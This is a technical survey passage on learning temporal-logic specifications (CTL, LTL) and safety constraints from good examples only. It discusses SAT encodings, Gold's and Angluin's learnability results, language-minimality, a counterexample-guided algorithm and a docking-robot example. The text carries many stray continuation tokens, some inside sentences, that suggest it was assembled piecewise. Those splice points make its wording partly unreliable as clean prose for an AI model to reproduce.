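Pommellet and colleagues made their samples by altering existing systems. For some samples they deleted lines from programs, as in the Peterson protocol described earlier. Besides the exclusion and fairness formulas, the samples made this way yielded AF c′, where c′ means that at least one process is using the resource, and AG ¬dead, which rules out deadlock. For other samples they changed the models directly by altering states, redirecting steps or adding new states. They used 234 samples with 11 to 698 states each, counted after merging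 bisimilar states.

The table shows how many of the 234 samples reached the ten-minute limit, followed by the average time on the 178 samples that every version of the tool finished. "Fewer rounds" refers to an estimate of how many fixed-point rounds each state needs, and "free negation" means any node may include a negation.

| Operators allowed | Basic encoding | Fewer rounds | Fewer rounds and free negation |
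|---|---|---|---|
| A operators only | 50; 46.9 s | 14; 6.5 s | 4; 2.3 s |
| A and E operators | 50; 42.7 s | 8; 5.4 s | 5; 3.4 s |
| EX, EG and EU only | 46; 32.0 s | 28; 5.1 s | 4; 2.0 s |

The two improvements together made the tool 12 to 20 times faster, while the choice of operators affected speed much less. Every average is over the same 178 samples, so the times exclude the 56 hardest, including those that some versions solved. The learned formulas were short, averaging 4.14 in size.

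### What the experiments measure

Both experiments measure how quickly a program finds a formula that fits the sample, but neither tests the formula on models outside the sample. Pommellet and colleagues' tool verifies each formula by model checking, but only against the models it learned from. Their samples also have no known right answer, since a mutated model differs from the original but is not necessarily harmful.

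Bordais and colleagues knew the correct formula because they had used it to label the models. They could have generated more random models and counted how often the learned formula gave them the same labels as the original, but they report only running times.

A standard counting argument suggests what such a test might show. With two facts and Roy and Neider's five operators, there are at most 2 × 7 × 16 × 29 × 46 = 298,816 ways to fill in a graph of five nodes. If a formula is wrong on more than a fraction ε of random models, the probability that it fits m independent ones is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Together, these bounds imply with 95% confidence that, for m = 120, any fitting formula of size five or less is wrong on at most about 12% of further models. For m = 20, the figure is 54%. Reducing this error bound to one in a million would take about 16 million models.

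Even that guarantee would cover only models from the same random generator, and these are unlike trained controllers. If each fact holds at each state with probability one half, AG(¬p ∨ ¬q) is true of a model with 40 reachable states about once in 100,000 draws. The good models would therefore mostly be tiny, and the large bad ones would tend to fail within a few steps of the start, whereas a controller that has passed its tests is more likely to fail rarely and late.

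### From 40 states to a controller

Forty states is very few for a controller. A robot on a 10 by 10 grid, with four headings and ten battery levels, has 4,000 states. Adding one person who can stand in any cell raises that to 400,000. Merging bisimilar states may reduce these numbers, but the reduction depends on which facts the model records.

The encoding described earlier needs |S| × (|S| + 1) round variables for each node of the formula and each model, where |S| is the number of states. For a formula with five nodes and a single model, this gives:

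| States | Round variables |
|---|---|
| 40 | 8,200 |
| 1,000 | 5,005,000 |
| 4,000 | 80,020,000 |
| 400,000 | about 800 billion |

Going from 40 to 1,000 states multiplies the number of round variables by 610. A modern solver might still handle one model of 1,000 states, but a sample of 20 would require 100 million round variables. The number of constraints grows even faster with formula length, because the encoding includes a separate copy of the "until" rule for every possible pair of children. Searching for the formula is the slow part, since checking a known formula takes time proportional to the size of the model.

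Pommellet and colleagues' estimate reduces the number of rounds, but it may not help much with a well-behaved robot. It assumes that a single path might visit every state in any group whose states can all reach one another. If the robot can always return to its starting state, all its reachable states form one such group, and the estimate is no better than the basic limit.

Restricting the operators could help more. EF f needs only one more round than the longest of the shortest paths to f, and AG can be written using EF. On an open grid of 20 by 50 cells, where the robot moves one cell at a time, no shortest path is longer than 68 steps. A learner that used only EF and AG for its fixed points would need 69 rounds instead of 1,001, or 69,000 round variables per node instead of about a million. It could still learn both AG ¬c and AG EF d.

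## Why do good examples alone not determine a specification?

Passive learning needs bad models as well as good ones, but bad models are often unavailable. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) points out that collecting the failures of a medical device or a self-driving car could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. *Learning Properties in LTL∩ACTL from Positive Examples Only* (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020) adds that someone who can only watch a system from outside can learn that it has not done something yet, but not that it cannot do it.

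Suppose an engineer's only example is M, the docking robot's model. The smallest formula that M satisfies is "true", which every model satisfies, including one where the robot crashes immediately. The most restrictive is M's characteristic formula, which only M and the models bisimilar to it satisfy.

Many formulas lie between these extremes. AG ¬c, AG EF d and AG(d → AX ¬d) all hold on M. The third requires the robot to leave the dock as soon as it has arrived. An engineer would want the first two and would probably regard the third as an accident of how someone drew M, but nothing in M shows which formulas are requirements. The learning problem is therefore ill-posed, meaning that many formulas fit the data and the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

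### Bounding the size and minimising the language

*Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (Avellaneda and Petrenko, 2019) proposes a way to address this problem for deterministic finite automata (DFAs), machines with finitely many states that read a sequence of symbols and then accept or reject it. Given some sequences to accept, the method searches for an automaton with at most n states whose language, the set of all sequences it accepts, is as small as possible. Both the limit on states and the minimisation of the language are necessary, because minimising only the number of states gives a one-state automaton that accepts everything, while minimising only the language gives an automaton that accepts only the examples.

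Roy and colleagues carried the idea over to linear-time formulas, and Roy and Neider to CTL. Given a model M and a size bound B, the task is to find a CTL formula Φ such that:

1. Φ holds on M;
2. the size of Φ is at most B;
3. for every CTL formula Φ′ that holds on M and has size at most B, either Φ′ does not imply Φ, or Φ implies Φ′.

Φ′ implies Φ if every model that satisfies Φ′ also satisfies Φ, so the language of Φ′ lies inside the language of Φ. Condition 3 excludes Φ if some Φ′ within the bound holds on M and has a strictly smaller language. Under the last clause, formulas equivalent to Φ do not disqualify it, because Φ also implies them. A formula that meets all three conditions is language-minimal. If there are several good models, "holds on M" becomes "holds on every good model".

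Small bounds illustrate the effect of the conditions. Assume that all eight temporal operators count as primitive and that the constant "true" is allowed. For B = 1, only "true" holds on M. For B = 2, M also satisfies ¬c, ¬d, EX d and EF d. EF d is not language-minimal, because EX d implies it. The other three formulas are language-minimal, because none of them implies another, but they concern only the robot's first moments.

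For B = 3, the language-minimal formulas include AG ¬c and AG EF d. No formula of size three or less that holds on M is strictly stronger than either, and neither implies the other. A learner that meets the three conditions may return either one, but only AG ¬c forbids collisions. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several answers can be minimal, because inclusion is only a partial order and each of two languages may contain something the other lacks. They ask for one minimal answer and leave finding them all to future work.

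One could try to break such ties by counting accepted sequences. In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider rank automata with at most n states by how many sequences of length up to 2n − 2 they accept. Two such automata with different languages differ on some sequence of at most that length. If one automaton's language is strictly contained in another's, its count is therefore lower, so an automaton with the lowest count is language-minimal. Deciding whether some automaton reaches a given count is NP-complete, and in their experiments the counting method was slower than the best existing algorithm.

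For CTL, one could count small models in the same way, but this would not reliably pick out the ban on collisions, AG ¬c. There are four single-state models over the facts c and d. AG ¬c accepts the two where c is false, and AG EF d accepts the two where d is true, so the formulas tie. Larger models might break the tie, but the number of models a formula accepts is unrelated to how much harm it prevents.

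Raising B does not solve the problem either. Every formula that holds on M also holds on all models bisimilar to M. M's characteristic formula holds only on those models, so no formula that holds on M has a smaller language. This formula has size 14, so once B reaches 14, the characteristic formula is the only language-minimal answer and the learner again returns a useless specification. Ehlers and colleagues, whose method needs a similar parameter, say that how to choose its value is an open question and suggest raising it until the result stops changing. With a single CTL model, we can be certain that the result will not change again only once it is the characteristic formula.

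### What Gold and Angluin proved

A learner might do better if good examples kept arriving. E. Mark Gold studied this case in 1967, partly to understand how children learn to speak. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys his results and the work that followed from them.

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings. A learner receives an endless sequence of strings from an unknown language. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string of the language must appear at least once. After each string, the learner names a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the correct language. It does not have to detect when it has reached that point. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every such sequence for every language in the class.

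The class of all finite languages is learnable, because the learner can name the set of strings it has seen so far. Gold proved that if we add even one infinite language to this class, no learner succeeds on all of it. For example, suppose the class consists of the finite sets of whole numbers and the set of all positive whole numbers. If we show the learner only 1s, it must eventually name {1}, since the sequence might continue like this for ever. Once it does, we show it 2 repeatedly until it names {1, 2}, then 3, and so on. The complete sequence contains every positive whole number, so the learner should settle on the infinite set, but it changes its answer infinitely often.

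The same argument applies to CTL without a size bound, with models in place of strings. For every finite collection of models, joining their characteristic formulas with "or" gives a formula that accepts exactly those models, up to bisimilarity. CTL also has formulas, such as "true", that accept infinitely many non-bisimilar models. So no learner can identify every CTL formula from good models alone, even if it sees all the models that the formula accepts. Regular languages, the languages that DFAs accept, include all the finite languages and some infinite ones, so they are not learnable from good examples alone either.

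In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that every language L in a learnable class must have a telltale, a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. If L has no telltale, then whenever a learner settles on L after finitely many strings, some smaller language in the class also contains those strings. If the learner then receives only strings from that smaller language, it will never correct itself. In Gold's example the infinite set has no telltale, because every finite subset of it is itself a language in the class. Conversely, a class is learnable if every language has a telltale and a program can list the telltale's members, even if the program never indicates that the list is complete.

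These results arise because good examples can show that a learner's guess is too small, since one outside the guess will eventually turn up, but cannot show that it is too large, since they all fit. Several researchers concluded that a learner should always guess a smallest language that fits the data, a policy known as the subset principle. Language-minimality applies this principle within a size bound. Lange and colleagues warn that the principle can be hard to follow, because some infinite classes are learnable only by learners that sometimes guess too large a language.

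### With a size bound, enough good models identify the formula

With a fixed set of facts and a fixed B, there are only finitely many CTL formulas, so the difficulty that Gold found disappears. Avellaneda and Petrenko's bound on the number of states has the same effect for automata.

Let L be the language of the target formula, which has size at most B, and let L₁, …, Lₘ be all the other languages of formulas of size at most B. For each Lᵢ that does not contain all of L, choose one model that is in L but not in Lᵢ. The set S of chosen models has at most m members, all good because they belong to L.

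Any formula of size at most B that accepts every model in S must accept everything in L. Otherwise, its language would be one of those for which we chose a model, and the formula would reject that model. The target fits the data and accepts nothing outside L. So once the learner has seen all of S, the target is language-minimal, and any other language-minimal formula is equivalent to it. From then on, a learner that always returns a language-minimal formula returns the target or an equivalent.

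Angluin called a set like S a characteristic set, a term unrelated to characteristic formulas. A telltale only has to exclude languages strictly smaller than L. A characteristic set also excludes languages that overlap L without containing it, which are the dangerous ones here. A language-minimal guess can never be strictly weaker than the target, because the target also fits the data and the guess would then not be minimal. But it can be incomparable with the target, as AG EF d is with AG ¬c, and then it accepts some models that the target forbids.

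The proof guarantees success only if the good models are varied enough. Suppose that the target is AG ¬c and that B = 3. To eliminate AG EF d, the learner needs a good model that never collides but can lose access to the dock, such as M′, where the battery can go flat. To eliminate ¬d, it needs a good model of a robot that starts at the dock, and to eliminate EF d, one of a robot that can never dock. To learn that only collisions matter, the learner therefore needs collision-free robots that fail in other ways but are still labelled good. Few engineers would think of recording a stranded robot as an example of good behaviour. If all the examples come from robots that also do their job, AG EF d fits them as well as AG ¬c does, however many there are.

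A single model is far from enough. {M} is a characteristic set only if the target implies every formula within the size bound B that holds on M. For B = 3, the target would have to imply both AG ¬c and AG EF d, but no formula of size three that holds on M implies both. For B ≥ 14, {M} is a characteristic set, but only for the characteristic formula of M and its equivalents.

### When the error can only be on the strict side

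A ban does not have to be exactly right to be useful. One that is too strict wastes time and money by rejecting some harmless controllers, while one that is too lenient passes a dangerous one. In 1987 Natarajan studied learners that may err only by being too strict. According to *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), such a learner must never label a negative example as positive.

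The natural method is to intersect all the hypotheses that contain every good example. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) explains why this makes no false-positive errors, meaning that the result never accepts anything the target forbids, however few examples there are. The target contains every good example, so it is one of the hypotheses being intersected, and the result lies inside it.

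Some classes of hypotheses are closed under intersection, meaning that the intersection of any hypotheses in the class is also in it. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides are an example, if the empty set counts as a rectangle. Any sample of points then has a single smallest rectangle that contains it, and this rectangle lies inside any target rectangle that contains the sample. In such a class, each sample has only one minimal hypothesis that contains it, and minimality alone guarantees that this hypothesis lies inside the target.

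Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, are not closed under intersection. The intersection of all the half-planes that contain a set of points is the convex hull of those points, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull is a safe answer, but it is not a half-plane. A learner that must return a half-plane can place its line against the hull from any direction, and each direction gives a different minimal half-plane. Unless the learner happens to choose the target's direction, its answer includes points that the target forbids.

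A learner that returns the hull of its sample can leave out good points. If the good points all lie on a circle, the hull leaves out every one that the learner has not yet seen. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* is about learners that must return a member of the class. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) credits Natarajan with proving that half-planes are not learnable from positive examples alone. According to *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026), the general condition for learnability is that the VC dimension of the class of all finite intersections must not grow too fast. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can split in every possible way. Intersections of half-planes can split any number of points on a circle in every way, so half-planes fail the condition.

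Like half-planes, CTL formulas of size at most B are not closed under intersection, because joining two formulas with "and" may produce one larger than B. For example, AG ¬c and AG EF d both have size three, but the shortest obvious way to combine them, AG(¬c ∧ EF d), has size six. Raising B to six admits this formula and also AG(d → AX ¬d), which has size five, but writing all three requirements under one AG takes ten subformulas. The bound that prevents the learner from returning the characteristic formula therefore also forces it to choose between requirements it should combine.

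A program could keep the guarantee by joining every language-minimal formula within the bound with "and", letting the result exceed that bound. The conjunction implies every formula of size at most B that holds on M, because each such formula is language-minimal or follows from one that is. If M satisfies the true requirement, and the requirement can be written with the recorded facts in at most B subformulas, the conjunction accepts nothing that the requirement forbids, even when M is the only good model.

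For B = 2 the conjunction is ¬c ∧ ¬d ∧ EX d. For B = 5 it implies AG(d → AX ¬d), so it bans any robot that can stay at the dock for two steps in a row. An engineer could read the list and delete accidental requirements like this one, losing the guarantee only for requirements that depended on the deleted items. The list could be long, but reading it seems a better use of the engineer's time than checking a single formula that the learner chose arbitrarily.

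*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* describes a different way to learn without closure. Natarajan had conjectured that closure remains necessary when a learner may err in both directions but must return a member of the class. The paper refutes this with a learner that picks at random among several hypotheses slightly larger than the intersection. The hypothesis it picks has only a small chance of containing any given forbidden point, so the total error stays low. This helps little with a safety ban, because every hypothesis the learner might pick accepts something outside the intersection.

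### Bounding the parts instead of the whole

Ehlers and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a bound that does not grow when requirements are combined. Their examples are infinite runs, each with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. Their specifications are sets of chains, each describing one way a run can go wrong.

A chain is a row of states with a label on each state and on each step to the next state. While reading a run, the chain may stay in a state if the current facts match that state's label, and it may move on if they match the step's label. It rejects the run if it can reach the last state and stay there for ever. For example, a chain of two states can express AG ¬c, where c means a collision. Both states match anything and the step between them matches c, so the chain rejects exactly the runs that contain a collision. To require that b eventually follows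 every a, the step instead matches "a and not b" and the last state matches "not b".

A run is acceptable if no chain rejects it. Adding another chain therefore adds another requirement that every acceptable run must meet, but does not change the length of the longest chain. Ehlers and colleagues call a specification n-tight if it accepts all the good runs, has no chain longer than n, and has the smallest language possible under these conditions.

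They prove that for any set of good runs and any n, all n-tight specifications have the same language. There are only finitely many chains of length up to n, so one can collect all those that reject no good run. Any other specification within the bound that accepts the good runs uses only chains from this collection, so it cannot reject anything more. Avellaneda and Petrenko's method, by contrast, can have several answers for the same number of states.

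The proof also gives the one-sided guarantee. Suppose the true requirement can be written with chains of length at most n and that all the example runs satisfy it. Then every chain in the requirement is in the collection, and the learned specification rejects every run that the requirement forbids.

Two facts give four combinations, each of which a label can include or leave out. A chain of length two has three labels, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible chains, and a chain of length three has five labels, which gives about a million. The algorithm only needs to find the strictest chains, those that would reject a good run if any label were enlarged, because enlarging a label can only make a chain reject more.

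Ehlers and colleagues tested the method on ten requirements for a bus, a shared connection between parts of a computer chip. For each one, they generated 50,000 random runs that satisfied it. With chains of length two, every requirement took less than a second. With length three, eight took about a second, one took two minutes, and one reached the ten-minute limit. The tool recovered all ten exactly when the chain length was right for each. One needed length three, and with length two the tool returned a specification that was too lenient.

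The method needs several thousand examples to work well. With too few, many chains remained and the tool often ran out of time. The examples were also unusually informative, because random runs that satisfy a requirement tend to break any other regularity. Logs from a working controller would be much more uniform, so the learned specification would stay too strict for longer.

Ehlers and colleagues suggest that a user who runs out of time can stop the tool while it is still adding chains. Each added chain rejects more runs, so the partial result must accept a superset of what the final one would accept, not a subset as they say. Stopping early gives up the one-sided guarantee, because a missing chain might be the one that forbids collisions.

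Chains cover only requirements that can be expressed both in linear-time logic and in the part of CTL that uses only A quantifiers. This includes AG ¬c but not AG EF d, because no set of runs can determine whether AG EF d holds. Taking the conjunction of all language-minimal CTL formulas also bounds each part rather than the whole, and it does cover AG EF d.

### Safe sets from demonstrations

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have met the same problem in work that does not use temporal logic. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner et al., 2023) starts from demonstrations by policies known to be safe. It summarises each policy by its feature expectations, the average amounts of certain measured quantities, called features, that the policy accumulates. Each of several unknown costs is a weighted sum of the features, and a policy is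 safe if each cost stays below an unknown limit.

Suppose that one safe policy averages 40 metres of fast driving and 1 minute near people per trip, and another averages 10 metres and 5 minutes. A policy that averages 25 metres and 3 minutes is halfway between them on both measures, so it cannot exceed a limit that both of them stay within. By the same reasoning, every policy whose averages lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated policies' averages is safe.

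The hull is the intersection of all convex sets that contain the demonstrations, so it is itself convex. Describing it can take many linear inequalities, but the method doesn't limit their number. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the hull is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe. It can still be very strict. For example, it excludes a policy that averages 10 metres and 1 minute, even though that policy looks safer than both demonstrations, because the method does not assume that lower feature values are safer.

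The guarantee also holds only on average, so a policy inside the hull may collide occasionally if the demonstrators did. The guarantee fails if the danger depends on something other than a weighted sum of the features.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) judges the hull method unsuitable for its test environments. The paper instead describes the safe set with a decision tree, which is easier to read and uses only the most informative features. This may well reduce overfitting, as the paper hypothesises, but a tree that ignores a feature places no limit on it. The paper also notes that many other methods try to avoid overly cautious constraints by seeking the most concise set that explains the demonstrations. That preference is the opposite of language-minimality, and it is more dangerous for a ban because it can permit behaviour that should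 be forbidden.

Knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve can supply the missing bad examples. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator takes the best safe route under a known objective. If the objective is to minimise steps and the demonstrator takes twelve to reach a goal eight steps away, every shorter route must pass through something forbidden. Their method samples routes that score better than the demonstration, treats them as unsafe, and solves an integer program to find a forbidden region consistent with both the safe and the unsafe routes.

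Everything in the result is guaranteed to be forbidden, but it may omit dangers that no demonstrator had to avoid, so it can err only by being too lenient. The inference also depends on the demonstrator's skill, because a clumsy detour looks the same as one around a hazard. Chou and colleagues show that the method can be adapted to suboptimal demonstrations.

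## How does the counterexample-guided algorithm choose a formula from one good model?

Roy and Neider's algorithm takes one good model M and a size bound B, and returns a language-minimal formula. It needs no bad models from the user because it generates its own. In each round it proposes a formula, compares it with the best one so far, and usually adds a generated model that later proposals must reject.

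### The loop

The algorithm maintains a current formula Φ, a set N of generated negative models and a set D of discarded formulas. It runs as follows:

1. Start with Φ = "true" and with N and D empty.
2. Look for a formula Φ′ of size at most B that holds on M, rejects every model in N and is not in D. If there is none, return Φ.
3. If Φ′ is equivalent to Φ, add Φ′ to D.
4. If Φ′ is strictly stronger than Φ, add to N a model that satisfies Φ but not Φ′. Then add Φ′ to D and make it the current formula.
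5. Otherwise, add to N a model that satisfies Φ′ but not Φ.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 2, called Infer, runs the SAT-based passive learner with M as the only positive model and N as the set of negative models. For each formula in D, it adds a constraint that blocks exactly that formula. Infer tries sizes from 1 up to B in order, so it always returns a smallest formula that is still available.

The model that step 4 generates rules out the old Φ and every formula that Φ implies, because they all accept this model. D blocks only formulas written in exactly the same way as a discarded one. For example, EX d ∧ EX d means the same as EX d but counts as a different formula, so the algorithm may have to discard several versions of one condition separately.

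Step 5 as given here corrects a misprint in Roy and Neider's pseudo-code, which calls for a model that satisfies Φ but not Φ′. Suppose that Φ is ¬c and Φ′ is EX d. A robot that stands still forever in open space satisfies ¬c but not EX d, so the printed instruction could add it to N. This would not rule out EX d, which is false of the robot, and the solver could propose EX d again without end. It would rule out AG ¬c, the formula that forbids collisions, because AG ¬c is true of the robot. If Φ′ is strictly weaker than Φ, no model fits the printed instruction. The termination proof in the same paper uses a model that satisfies Φ′, as step 5 does here. Roy and colleagues made a similar slip in their linear-time version, where the text describes the algorithm correctly but the pseudo-code swaps the conditions in steps 4 and 5.

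### Why the loop ends with a minimal formula

Three facts remain true after every round:

- Φ holds on M, and it is either "true" or a formula of size at most B.
- Φ rejects every model in N. In step 4, the new Φ rejects the new model by construction and the older ones because step 2 required it. Step 5 adds only a model that Φ rejects.
- Φ implies every formula in D. Step 3 adds a formula equivalent to Φ. Step 4 adds the new Φ itself, which implies the old Φ and therefore everything the old Φ implied.

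The loop must end because there are only finitely many formulas of size at most B over a fixed set of facts, and Infer never returns the same one twice. It cannot return Φ′ again because steps 3 and 4 add Φ′ to D, and step 5 adds to N a model that Φ′ accepts.

To prove minimality, suppose that the loop ends with Φ although some formula Ψ of size at most B holds on M and is strictly stronger than Φ. Ψ is not in D, because Φ implies everything in D but does not imply Ψ. Ψ also rejects every model in N, because Φ does and Ψ is stronger. So Infer could still have returned Ψ, and the loop would not have ended.

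The proof also shows that a user who stops the algorithm early still gets a formula that holds on M. The current formula only becomes stronger, so this one may be weaker than the formula a full run would reach.

### Two runs on the docking robot

Let M again be the docking robot's model. At s0, neither fact holds, and the robot can wait or dock. From the docked state s1, it can only return to s0. All eight temporal operators count as primitive, and B = 3.

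Apart from "true", the smallest formulas that hold on M are ¬c, ¬d, EX d and EF d. Infer may return any of these four first, depending on how the SAT solver happens to search. Here is a run that begins with EF d:

| Proposal | Relation to the current formula | Generated negative | New current formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF d | stronger than "true" | no facts, for ever | EF d |
| EX d | stronger than EF d | docked, then no facts for ever | EX d |
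| AG EF d | neither implies the other | docked and undocked in turn, starting docked | EX d |
| EG EX d | stronger than EX d | docked and undocked in turn, starting undocked | EG EX d |
| none left | | | EG EX d |

EG EX d holds on M because the robot can wait at s0 forever while a docked state stays one step away. EX d only requires a docked state to be one step away at the start. The last generated model satisfies EX d but not EG EX d, because the only next state from the dock is undocked. With B = 2, the run would have ended at EX d.

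In the third row, the alternating robot can always return to the dock, so it satisfies AG EF d. It starts at the dock and leaves at the first step, so it doesn't satisfy EX d. M satisfies both formulas, but adding this robot's model to N permanently rules out AG EF d.

A run that begins with ¬c goes differently:

| Proposal | Relation to the current formula | Generated negative | New current formula |
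|---|---|---|---|
| ¬c | stronger than "true" | collision, for ever | ¬c |
| EX d | neither implies the other | collision and docked at once, for ever | ¬c |
| AG ¬c | stronger than ¬c | no facts, then collision for ever | AG ¬c |
| EG ¬c | weaker than AG ¬c | no facts, free to stay so or to collide for ever | AG ¬c |
| AX ¬c | weaker than AG ¬c | collision, then no facts for ever | AG ¬c |
| ¬EF c | equivalent to AG ¬c | none needed | AG ¬c |
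| none left | | | AG ¬c |

In this example, the first proposal determines the result. Each new current formula implies the previous one, so the final formula implies the first proposal. A run that begins with ¬c ends with AG ¬c, because that is the only language-minimal formula within the bound that implies ¬c. A run that begins with ¬d ends with EG ¬d, which requires that the robot be able to stay away from the dock forever. Runs that begin with EX d or EF d end with EG EX d. All three results correctly solve the problem as Roy and Neider pose it, but only AG ¬c forbids collisions.

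AG EF d, which requires that the robot never lose access to the dock, is also language-minimal for B = 3, but the algorithm can never return it here. Of the four possible first proposals, AG EF d implies only EF d, so the run would have to start with EF d. Infer then tries the other formulas of size two before any of size three. EX d is always still available at that point, because it implies EF d and therefore rejects everything that EF d rejects. Once EX d is the current formula, the result must imply it, and AG EF d does not. The algorithm therefore excludes AG EF d because Infer tries smaller formulas first, an order that has nothing to do with safety.

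### What the generated negatives are evidence of

A generated model enters N only because it satisfies one formula and not another. Roy and Neider call these models "undesirable", but nobody has observed them or judged them harmful.

None of the four robots generated in the run from EF d ever collides. The last one, which docks at every second step, is what M becomes under a controller that docks whenever it can. The resulting formula, EG EX d, rejects this controller, even though it may be the best one available. In the run from ¬c, every generated robot collides or can collide, but only because the solver happened to propose a formula about collisions first.

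The generated negatives therefore add no information about harm. The algorithm uses them to compare formulas, and the result depends only on M, the size bound, the choice of operators and how the solver searches. Counting the negatives as tests that the formula has passed would be a mistake.

Computed negatives can be informative if there is an independent standard for what is wrong. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, the program first computes two approximations of the set of physical systems for which a given controller output is correct. The smaller approximation leaves out some systems that belong in the set, and the larger one includes some that do not. Systems inside the smaller approximation serve as positive models, and systems outside the larger one serve as negatives. Nobody has to observe these negatives either, but the controller output is incorrect for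 each of them.

### The cost of comparing two formulas

The algorithm can compare Φ′ with Φ using at most two CTL satisfiability checks. Such a check decides whether a CTL formula has any model, which is different from checking a formula on a given model. The algorithm first checks Φ′ ∧ ¬Φ. If this formula has a model, Φ′ does not imply Φ, and the model found is the one required in step 5. Otherwise, the algorithm checks Φ ∧ ¬Φ′. If this formula has a model, Φ′ is strictly stronger than Φ, and step 4 can use that model. If not, Φ and Φ′ are equivalent.

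Friedmann, Latte and Lange (2013), in *Satisfiability Games for Branching-Time Logics*, treat satisfiability as a game. One player tries to show that the formula has a model, and the other tries to show that it has none, as they break the formula into its parts. A winning strategy for the first player provides a model. Roy and Neider cite a preliminary version of this work for their satisfiability subroutine.

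For example, we can build a model of the formula EF d ∧ ¬EX d, which arises in the run from EF d. The first state must satisfy EF d, and none of its next states may have d. EF d requires either d now or EF d again at some next state. If we choose d now, we only need a next state without d, and a state with no facts and a step to itself is enough. The resulting model describes a robot that starts docked, leaves and never returns. Choosing "later" at every step would never produce a docked state, so under the rules of the game, the player building the model loses by postponing d forever.

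CTL satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, as Friedmann and colleagues note, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Every satisfiable CTL formula has a finite model of at most exponential size, a result that Lück (2015), in *Quirky Quantifiers*, credits to Emerson and Halpern, so steps 4 and 5 can always find a finite model to add. But according to *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022), some satisfiable formulas have only models of at least exponential size.

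A large generated model also slows down later rounds, because every model in N becomes part of the next SAT encoding, whose size grows with the square of the model's number of states.

Short formulas may not come close to these worst cases. The comparison involves at most 2B + 2 subformulas, which is eight for B = 3, and no generated model in the two runs above has more than two states. Lück shows that the problem is only NP-complete, with models of polynomial size, if no temporal operator occurs inside another. AG ¬c belongs to this easier class, but AG EF d nests one operator inside another, and two levels of nesting already make the problem as hard as it is for CTL in general. A learner that uses only AG and EF falls in between, since satisfiability for that fragment is PSPACE-complete.

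The number of rounds is probably the greater worry. Even with five nodes and two facts, there can be hundreds of thousands of candidates, and the proof of termination shows only that no formula comes up twice. A generated model often rules out many formulas at once, but the algorithm is not designed to look for one that does.

### No implementation for CTL

Roy and Neider leave implementing the algorithm to future work, and no implementation of the whole loop seems to have appeared since. Bordais and colleagues released an open-source prototype of their passive learner. They mention learning from positive examples as one use for such a learner, but the user must supply both good and bad models to the prototype. The same is true of *LearnCTL*, the tool that accompanies Pommellet and colleagues' paper.

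The closest measurements come from related algorithms for finite automata and linear-time formulas. Neider and Roy's survey of linear-time learning lists only one method, by Roy and colleagues, as guaranteeing language-minimality.

### Measurements for automata

Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm for finite automata works much like the loop above. Roy and colleagues observed that many of its rounds produce an automaton whose language is no smaller than the current automaton's, so they moved the language comparison into the SAT problem.

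Their "symbolic" method uses the fact that two automata with n states each have at most n² pairs of states. One group of variables records which pairs the old and new automata can reach by reading the same word. The constraints forbid any pair in which the new automaton accepts and the old one rejects, so the new language is contained in the old one. Another group of variables encodes a word, of length at most n², that the old automaton accepts and the new one rejects. Every solution therefore has a strictly smaller language than the old one, and the method needs no generated negatives.

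Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on 28 random automata with two to ten states. Each run used 1,000 words to accept, taken from one automaton, and had a limit of 1,000 seconds. On average, the symbolic method needed 0.14 times as many rounds, which the paper's introduction rounds to about one tenth, and it avoided generating thousands of counterexamples. But it took 1.09 times as long as the older method on average. The paper claims that the symbolic method takes less computation because it needs fewer rounds, which is hard to accept given the slightly longer running time. This result suggests that solving larger SAT problems offset the time saved by running fewer rounds.

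### Measurements for linear-time formulas

Comparing languages is harder for linear-time formulas over finite words, and Roy and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method they call semi-symbolic. With each new formula, the solver must also find a word that the current formula accepts and the new one rejects. This excludes equivalent and weaker formulas in advance, so the set D is no longer needed. The solver can still propose formulas that are incomparable with the current one, and the algorithm eliminates these with generated words.

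To guarantee a minimal result, the solver would have to consider words of length up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the size bound. For n = 10, that number has 617 digits. The experiments used a limit of 8, and according to the paper, the method no longer solves the stated problem with this limit.

A similar method for CTL would have the solver construct a small model alongside each formula. Roy and Neider mention an encoding by Bertrand, Fearnley and Schewe that searches for small models of formulas in a probabilistic version of CTL. One or two states were enough throughout the runs on M, so a low limit on the number of states might do little harm when B is small.

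Roy and colleagues tested the semi-symbolic and the counterexample-guided methods on two kinds of data, with a size bound of ten:

- For each of twelve common specification patterns, such as "a₀ never happens", they generated 10,000 words of length ten that satisfy it. The semi-symbolic method was on average 173.9% faster, or about 2.7 times as fast.
- They divided 10,000 words from a simulated drone into three clusters and learned a formula for each. The semi-symbolic method was on average 260.73% faster, or about 3.6 times as fast.

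Both methods started with small formulas and none of the good words, and added a good word only when the current formula rejected it. This kept the constraint problems small even though the samples were large. A CTL learner with many good models could do the same.

The twelve patterns can also be used to check accuracy, because the correct formula for each is known. The semi-symbolic method learned a formula at least as strict as the original pattern in five of the twelve cases, and the counterexample-guided method did so in three. In the other cases, the learned formula accepted some word that the pattern forbids.

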